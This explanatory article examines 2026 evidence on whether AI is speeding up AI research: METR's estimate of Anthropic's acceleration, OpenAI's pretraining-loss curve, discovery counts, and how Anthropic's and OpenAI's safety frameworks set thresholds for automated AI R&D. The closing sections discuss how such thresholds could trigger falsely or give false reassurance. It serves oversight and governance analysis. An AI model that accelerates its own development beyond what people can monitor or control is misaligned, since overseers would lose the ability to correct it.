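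The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged the rate to be about 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

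Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

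The index also has the same gaps as the benchmarks it combines. If Anthropic got better at training models on verifiable tasks, the index would rise faster even if the models' judgment about research didn't improve any faster. Kinniment and colleagues observe that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure as models improve.

The figures from Anthropic are easier to compare side by side.

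| Evidence | Factor | What increased |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 | Researchers' sense of their own speed |
| Code records, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Capability index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores |
| Capability index, all developers' models | 1.4 | The same, with other companies' models in the analysis |

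These numbers don't necessarily conflict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose each accounted for half of past progress. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor has to increase ninefold.

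Cotra's own range is four- to ninefold at the start of an acceleration. The figure would be perhaps tenfold by now, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Tenfold is close to the result of the staff polls, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the polls are unreliable and the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

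METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

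Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up research. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but running experiments is a different use of computing power.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labor alone, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress is four times as fast, and more than half of the increase depends on the extra chips. In Cotra's calculation, a threefold increase in computing power for experiments would reduce the increase in labor needed from ninefold to threefold.

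Whether to credit AI with the effect of those chips depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI. But a regulator could still slow it by limiting computing power for research, which is why Tadepalli thinks the distinction matters.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the break in the trend. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it got the same benefit from this kind of training later than OpenAI did.

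This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis also supports it, since three of the four capability metrics examined had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models. METR had more evidence than outsiders do, including internal measures it could not publish, so its judgment deserves some weight. More data could help settle the question. A one-time change in training would probably leave Anthropic improving at a new steady rate, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep raising the rate, unless other inputs run short.

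### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. For each token (a word or part of a word), the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over a text is the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

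Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that was kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls about as much in five months as it did in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

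Unlike a benchmark score, loss doesn't depend on whether someone chose representative tasks, and a model can't reach a perfect score. But loss is a poor measure of what a model can do for a researcher. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in those years, mostly through post-training, and loss hardly reflects that improvement. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

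The measurement may also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons between models from before and after the change.

The break in the trend could also have ordinary causes. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, then applied the human research it had accumulated and used computing power it already had, loss would have dropped quickly without much help from AI. Pachocki wrote that AI might bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that those advances had not yet begun.

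The data include only a few models since February, so they can't distinguish well between a lasting acceleration and a burst of catching up. The break in the trend is evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but only weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

### Evidence from other sciences

Other sciences have no equivalent of a loss curve. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT studied scientists' use of AI in September 2026 and found that it helped less in the laboratory. You would expect this if experiments take as long as before and AI mostly speeds up reading, coding and writing.

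Counting discoveries avoids having to ask scientists how much time they save. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) took this approach in August, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The result can depend heavily on when the count ends. OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results two months later, so a series ending in August would have missed them all, while one ending in October would have shown an enormous jump. It would take several more years of data to tell whether mathematicians and their agents are now solving important problems at a permanently higher rate, or whether the models quickly solved the problems that suited them.

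Counts of papers are even harder to interpret, because agents have made papers easy to write. A field could publish twice as many papers without learning any more. In sciences without a proof checker, someone would have to decide which results are sound and how much each one matters before a count could show that discovery had sped up.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies use some of this evidence to decide when they need stronger safety measures. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for automated AI research because AI that speeds up its own development could become dangerous before people know how to control it.

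In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" if two conditions hold, as Cotra summarizes them:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

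OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined its levels by both what a model can do and how fast progress is. A model reached the "high" level if it was as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "critical" level was to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

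Anthropic's threshold has been difficult to apply because the company's estimates are so close to 2. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

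By November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. The benchmark data can't settle this, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the policy requires twice the fastest earlier rate, not twice the average. The second condition is just as uncertain, since estimates of AI's share of the acceleration range from about 80% to less than half.

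Anthropic also estimates the pace of progress in its recent system cards, because high scores on automated tests are no longer very informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration was 1.5 or more in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Outsiders who looked only at released models could have argued that there had been one large jump but no lasting change in the rate.

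### False alarms and false reassurance

A threshold based on narrow tests can trigger a response too early. In 2024, agents given two hours on RE-Bench already scored four times as high as human experts given the same time. A company that treated this as a sign of automated research would have taken drastic measures over models that could not do a researcher's job. Those measures would have been expensive, and staff and governments might then have taken the next warning less seriously.

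Tests of open-ended research can cause the opposite mistake. A company might wrongly conclude that because its model can't complete a research project, it can't be speeding up AI development dangerously. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for a similar gap in its argument, which didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

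Evidence from later in 2026 strengthens this criticism. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors rejected both papers by Opus 4.8. METR found that even Anthropic's internal models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own. But METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. If that attribution is right, a safety policy that took effect only once an agent could pass as a researcher would not have been triggered by a doubling in the pace of progress. If Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right, AI contributed less, but the rejected papers still could not have ruled out a large contribution.

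Measuring the pace directly avoids both mistakes, but the results come late. A company can only measure how good a model is once the model exists, and by then it may already be helping to build the next one. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month delay in measuring it allows six months of progress at the old rate. A company can reduce this problem by also acting on forecasts. Anthropic's policy, for example, counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

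Pachocki proposes limits that companies could apply earlier in development, based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures, but objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss barely changed while models learned to do much of the work that AI researchers now give them, so a limit based on loss alone could have given people false reassurance.
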